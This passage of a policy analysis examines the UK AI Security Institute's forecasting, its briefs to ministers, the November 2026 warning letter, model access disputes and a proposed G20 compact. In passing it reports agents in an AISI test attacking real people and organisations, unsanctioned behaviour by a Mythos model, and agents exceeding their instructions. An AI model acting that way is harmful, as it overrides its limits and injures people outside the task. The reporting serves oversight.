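| Research scientist | Quick studies of uncertain questions, such as capability trends or effects on jobs | Broad knowledge of AI, with depth in a topic or method | £65,000 to £145,000 |
| Research lead | Directing research on possible paths to artificial general intelligence, perhaps with a team | A record of leading research that others could act on | £65,000 to £145,000 |
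| Product lead | Rapid briefs on new developments, and finding out what readers made of them | Exceptional writing, ideally with experience of journalism or newsletters | £85,000 to £95,000 |

Roughly half of an AISI researcher's pay is an allowance for technical talent. At the lowest level, the base salary is £35,720 and the allowance adds between £29,280 and £39,280. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI still pays less than private companies, but they think it has been good at attracting talented people anyway.

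In some roles, vetting limits recruitment more than pay does. Research scientists at the AI Security Institute (AISI) need security clearance, which requires at least two years of UK residence. The research lead must be able to pass Developed Vetting, a deeper check that AISI says is largely restricted to UK nationals. For other jobs, AISI often encourages people of any nationality to apply. The stricter rule lets the research lead see more of the government's secret material, but it excludes foreign researchers who may have inside knowledge of American or Chinese developers.

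The product lead has a different job from the researchers. UK AISI says this person might write a fast report on a new model and its implications for several policy areas, turn the team's research into a regular publication, and interview readers about how to improve both. Before the interview, candidates write about a technical AI development from the past week and explain what it means for a senior policymaker who is interested in AI, and the panel then questions them about it. Because candidates choose the development, the exercise also tests whether they can tell which news matters.

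Feedback from readers can make briefs clearer, but it can also make them worse if the team measures success by how much ministers like them. A busy minister may prefer a brief with one confident message to a more accurate one with a range. The product lead could instead judge a brief by whether readers, when asked, can say what they think the probability is and what would change it.

### A model brief

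A product lead briefing ministers in May 2026 on AISI's new cyber estimate might have written the following. The facts come from AISI, but the probability, confidence ratings and advice are invented.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Fact | The length of cyber task that the best AI models complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, beat that trend. Nobody was defending the test systems. |
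| Judgement | Growth is likely (55% to 75%) to continue at least this fast until the end of November. Models would then complete tasks at least twice as long as they can now. |
| Confidence | High that growth has been rapid, since leaving out any one model barely changes the estimate. Low in how far the new models exceed the trend, since only six of the test tasks take experts eight hours or more. |
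| Implication | If growth continues, attackers will need less time and skill to exploit known software flaws. Departments should list their unrepaired systems by the end of June and start with those that hold personal data. We will update this brief once AISI has longer tests. |

The brief leaves out the old eight-month figure because ministers would probably compare it with the new one and draw the wrong conclusion. It also leaves out the limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which is harder to justify. After AISI's July tests with larger token budgets, the product lead would have had to tell ministers that the May brief had probably understated the growth available to a well-funded attacker.

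The judgement has a deadline and a probability, but it would have been hard to score because the tests had become too easy for the best models and AISI had published no newer doubling time by late November. A better forecast would predict something AISI was sure to observe, such as whether a model would break into the next simulated network AISI built. The Jakarta Post reported in December that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest network the first time AISI used it.

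A brief should give the probability of continued growth, which AISI's own announcement of that result left out. The institute called the rate of progress since April "striking" and said there was no evidence that it would slow down. Someone who put the chance of continued growth at anywhere from 55% to 95% could have written that. A minister deciding whether to replace old computers this year or next would want to know which figure AISI had in mind.

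### From the letter to Parliament

AISI has more direct access to the Prime Minister than most research bodies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025. According to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025), she was to report directly to him and to the technology secretary, and split her time between Downing Street and the institute.

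The route from findings to policy was especially short in November 2026. In a letter dated Sunday 29 November, AISI's directors gave their main conclusion, that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham read that conclusion the next day to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the Prime Minister. His office announced his response at 3.14 that afternoon and published the directors' letter ten minutes later. That evening he sent the committee a two-page letter, *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (Burnham, 2026).

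Burnham kept the directors' words "highly uncertain" when he quoted them, but his own language was firmer. WSOC-TV reported that he told MPs "we're at the tipping point", while his office wrote in its press release that the world was still approaching one. He also said that it was not "all doom". Headlines mentioned the tipping point but mostly left out the uncertainty. Analysts can't control what politicians and journalists repeat, but they can put the probability and its limits in the same sentence, as the directors did, so that anyone who quotes the conclusion has to cut the qualification deliberately.

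The Prime Minister also told MPs about a cyberattack that had forced the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, to take services offline the week before. Burnham said the attack's speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Speed alone is weak evidence of this, because ordinary automated tools are also fast. Investigators had not yet established who was responsible.

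He also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined, which is more than six times the monthly average for that period. IBTimes UK noted that he gave no breakdown. Without the underlying numbers, MPs couldn't tell whether the monthly total had risen from 5 to 35 or from 500 to 3,500. Victims may also have become more likely to suspect AI after months of news about it. The increase in reports is a good reason to investigate, but it can't show how much AI has increased the number of attacks.

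### What the letter changed

Several of the measures that the Prime Minister's Office announced together had begun months earlier, so they cannot all be credited to AISI's letter. In September, Burnham had told the UN General Assembly that AI would be the main focus of Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of leading economies, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. He had also proposed "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI.

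| Measure | What came before the letter | Probable effect of the letter |
|---|---|---|
| AI at the top of the G20 agenda | Burnham's promise at the UN in September | More urgency and a clearer reason |
| International standards | The same speech | Possibly the deadline for AISI's proposals, before the next G20 meeting in Miami |
| £500 million for AI testing and cyber defence | The Budget | None |
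| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | MPs were examining its protections in October | None |
| Review of every department's cyber defences | The attack on the DWP | Little |
| Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham | A Cabinet seat for the AI minister, by early September | Possibly large |
| Public warning about AI that builds AI | Similar warnings from companies and researchers | Large, since Burnham quoted the letter |

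The Cabinet committee is the change most likely to last. It gives the Prime Minister a regular way to make departments answer for their plans, which a minister who attends Cabinet can't do alone. The letter's role in creating it is uncertain. Burnham's office said he had formed his view in conversations with AISI and the heads of AI companies over several days, and he spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis the day before the letter's date. The directors may partly have been writing down what they had already told him, in which case AISI's advice mattered more than the letter.

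The attack on the DWP is the other obvious cause. Unlike the problem the letter concerned, it had already happened. It also exposed a gap in the government's bill, which does not cover the government's own services. The bill sets tougher security rules for services such as health, energy and water and requires them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham promised an amendment committing the government to review whether the rules should also cover its own services.

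The letter doesn't seem to have changed the government's approach to legislation. In September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told MPs that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In November the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. After the letter, ministers still wanted an international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

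The planned agreement, the Manchester Compact, has four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to notice when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how companies manage the risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

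Governments could tell fairly easily whether a company had reported an incident or let in an outside expert. A promise to ensure that AI does what people want would be very different, because nobody can yet guarantee this and companies would be committing to solve a research problem. The compact would need some intermediate test, such as how quickly a company can stop an agent that has exceeded its instructions.

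Timing is a more serious difficulty. G20 leaders will meet in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, almost exactly a year after the letter. If AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months holds, the length of cyber task that models can complete will grow nearly sixfold in that year. The directors thought that AI could also speed up AI research substantially during 2027. The Straits Times reported that Burnham accepted the world couldn't wait for the summit. AISI's proposed standards could therefore do more good than the compact over the next year, but only if companies choose to follow them.

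### The American position

Britain has no major AI developer of its own, so most of the companies the compact would affect are American. President Trump has made winning the AI race against China a priority and has dismissed international guardrails. He wrote in September that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The G20 works by consensus, so his opposition could reduce the compact to general principles or prevent it.

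His objection has some force. If American companies slowed down to satisfy inspectors and Chinese companies didn't, the United States could lose its lead without making anyone safer. Both countries belong to the G20, so a compact could bind them both, but only if each could check that the other was complying. Americans may also notice that Britain would give up little by asking for restraint.

American policy has been less consistent than Trump's remarks suggest. In October his new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). This requirement overlaps with Burnham's second guardrail. Incident reporting is probably the easiest place to start, because a government that wants to win a race also needs to know when its companies lose control of their agents.

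### Access depends on goodwill

AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of approved partners on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to submit the model to AISI for testing beforehand, although American organisations had received access. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

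A letter AISI wrote that same month supports the report. In it, AISI said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, The Indian Express later reported. This also suggests that Anthropic hadn't singled AISI out.

Anthropic's reason is less clear, and it did not answer ITPro's question about it. LBC attributes the decision to a White House request that companies keep new models from AISI. Politico reported the request on 24 September, more than three weeks after the launch, and described it as a request to wait until American agencies had finished their own reviews. LBC may still be right, since the White House could have made the request privately much earlier. In June the United States had also temporarily blocked foreign users from two other Anthropic models, so the company had reason to be cautious about sharing its strongest ones abroad.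 By late September, Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

The White House then changed its mind. The Telegraph reported the reversal on 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), and LBC credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. Narayan announced the next day that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Mythos 5.1 was the only model that ministers confirmed AISI had lost access to. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release in September.

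Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, so the interruption could have been longer. A 17-day delay would do little harm to a forecast, because at AISI's estimated rate the length of cyber task that models can complete grows by only about 9% in that time. Missing a model altogether would do much more harm. In May, AISI's only evidence that progress might have risen above its trend line came from two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If their developers had withheld both, AISI would have reported a steady trend and had no reason to doubt it.

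If a company withholds a model from AISI, AISI often can't test it after launch either, because companies offer some of their strongest models only to selected customers and keep others for their own researchers. Forecasters would then lack results from the models that matter most. At a minimum, AISI should publish each trend with a list of the leading models it hasn't tested, so that readers know when the trend line might be too low.

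A committee of MPs wants access to AI models to be backed by law instead of depending on developers' goodwill. It began its inquiry in October by questioning former employees of AI companies, representatives of four developers, and AISI (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)). Its November report listed the lack of statutory power to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee proposed a new regulator that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, block a model's release or suspend a service.

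Such a law would help with models that companies want to sell in Britain. Stuart Harvey, head of the software company Datactic, told ITPro that the government should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. But Britain couldn't easily enforce the law on a model used only inside a company's American offices, or make a company defy an order from the White House. A legal right to access would make casual refusals harder, though access during a dispute with Washington would still depend on diplomacy. Narayan made much the same point in October, warning that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

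Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI depend less on early access. It could help British testing companies grow, set requirements for the evaluators that government hires, and research ways to verify AI systems and trace what agents do. They caution that the institute shouldn't overstretch its technical staff, and that supporting an industry would need a political decision to widen its remit.

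The research on tracing agents looks like the most valuable of these ideas for forecasting. If banks and websites could identify AI agents, a government team could measure how people use them without asking developers for anything. Helping private testing companies might be good for the economy, but ministers wouldn't learn from it what a developer's unreleased model can do.

### The companies' own figures

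Much of the evidence about automated research comes from the companies doing it, and early access doesn't solve that problem. AISI can test a model, but it can't observe from outside how much of Anthropic's work Claude leads or how many hours OpenAI's agents work. The Commons committee also found that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

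In the best outside check so far, METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated how much the company's progress had accelerated. On that evidence, a government that relied on the report would have been less concerned than it should have been. But METR examined only one company, and it gave little weight to the staff's much higher estimates of their own productivity. Companies may also exaggerate their progress to impress investors. The bias in their claims could go either way, even within one company, so officials can't correct for it with a standard adjustment.

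AISI could reduce the problem by asking every developer for the same few figures, defining those figures itself, and checking a sample against the companies' records. To do this, it would need either the companies' consent or the kind of law the committee wants. Until then, a brief to ministers should mark which facts AISI measured and which it took from a company.

### Staff who move between companies and government

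People who understand frontier AI well enough to forecast it have often worked for the companies that build it, or could earn more there. Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the case of Matt Clifford in the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to stay on as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious to manage by having someone step aside from particular decisions.

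Pressures like those in Clifford's case could affect AISI's researchers, though his case doesn't show that they have conflicts of interest. A forecaster who hopes to join an AI company may hesitate to embarrass it. One who has just left a company may still hold its assumptions, for example that models will keep improving as developers make them larger and train them with more computing power. Assumptions are harder to deal with than financial interests because people don't think to declare them.

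A ban on hiring from AI companies would probably make the forecasts worse, because outsiders are easier to mislead about how training works. People who change jobs also don't always stay loyal to their old employers. Some of the sharpest criticism MPs heard in October came from people who had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety. AISI could publish its senior staff's interests and make departing staff wait before they lobby former colleagues. It could also have someone from a different background challenge each major forecast, which is the only one of these measures that would do much about shared assumptions.

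### What the public can't see

The AI Security Institute (AISI) keeps some of its work secret for good reasons. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals, and companies wouldn't share unreleased models with an institute that published their trade secrets. AISI has also been open about its own mistakes. On 28 July it discovered that agents in one of its tests had attacked real people and organisations, and it published a technical report on 4 August.

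Secrecy is harder to justify for the forecasts themselves. An attacker would learn almost nothing useful from knowing that AISI puts the chance of some event by 2028 at 60%. Ministers might want to keep such a number secret for fear that it would alarm the public or commit the government to a response, but these reasons are political and have little to do with security.

The November letter became public because the Prime Minister asked AISI to publish it. By choosing which warnings to release, a government also affects how reliable its forecasters appear. Suppose a team gives a 70% chance to each of 20 events, and 14 of them happen. If ministers publish only the forecasts that came true, outsiders see a perfect record. If they publish only the most worrying ones, the team may look alarmist even though its judgement was sound. AISI could avoid this by giving each numerical forecast to a parliamentary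 committee as soon as it is made, and publishing the whole set two years later, except for any that would reveal secret evidence.

### Who gains from a warning

Sceptics can also point out that an institute may gain money and influence by warning of danger. Burnham responded by giving AISI the job of proposing international standards, and he offered its expertise to companies and other countries. The Budget's £500 million will pay for frontier AI testing, among other things, and is more than seven times AISI's annual £66 million. The team's recruitment material lists "making developments salient" among its colleagues' tasks, which goes a little beyond informing ministers.

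The money is weaker evidence of self-interest than it looks. It came in the Budget, before the directors wrote their letter. It also has to fund AI-powered cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils, and the government hasn't said how much AISI will get. The institute's influence grew after the letter, but it would also have grown if the warning was correct and ministers needed more help.

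AISI also has reasons to play down dangers. It depends on companies that can stop sharing their models, and on a British government that wants good relations with Washington. ITPro noted that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 shortly after AISI published its findings about unsanctioned behaviour by Mythos 5. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was retaliating, but an evaluator who saw that sequence might wonder whether to soften the next report. Nobody can say which pressure is stronger, so ministers can infer little from AISI's motives about whether a particular warning is too strong or too weak, and have to examine the evidence for it.

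Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* in October that AISI keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China but is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. ControlAI wants AISI to become a regulator. If it did, AISI would gain authority whenever its warnings persuaded Parliament to tighten the rules, and companies might share less with researchers who could punish them over the findings.

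The Commons committee's plan would avoid most of this. AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and a separate regulator would enforce the limits. The drawback is that Britain would need a second group of staff who understand frontier AI, and the regulator would probably recruit many of them from AISI or the AI companies.
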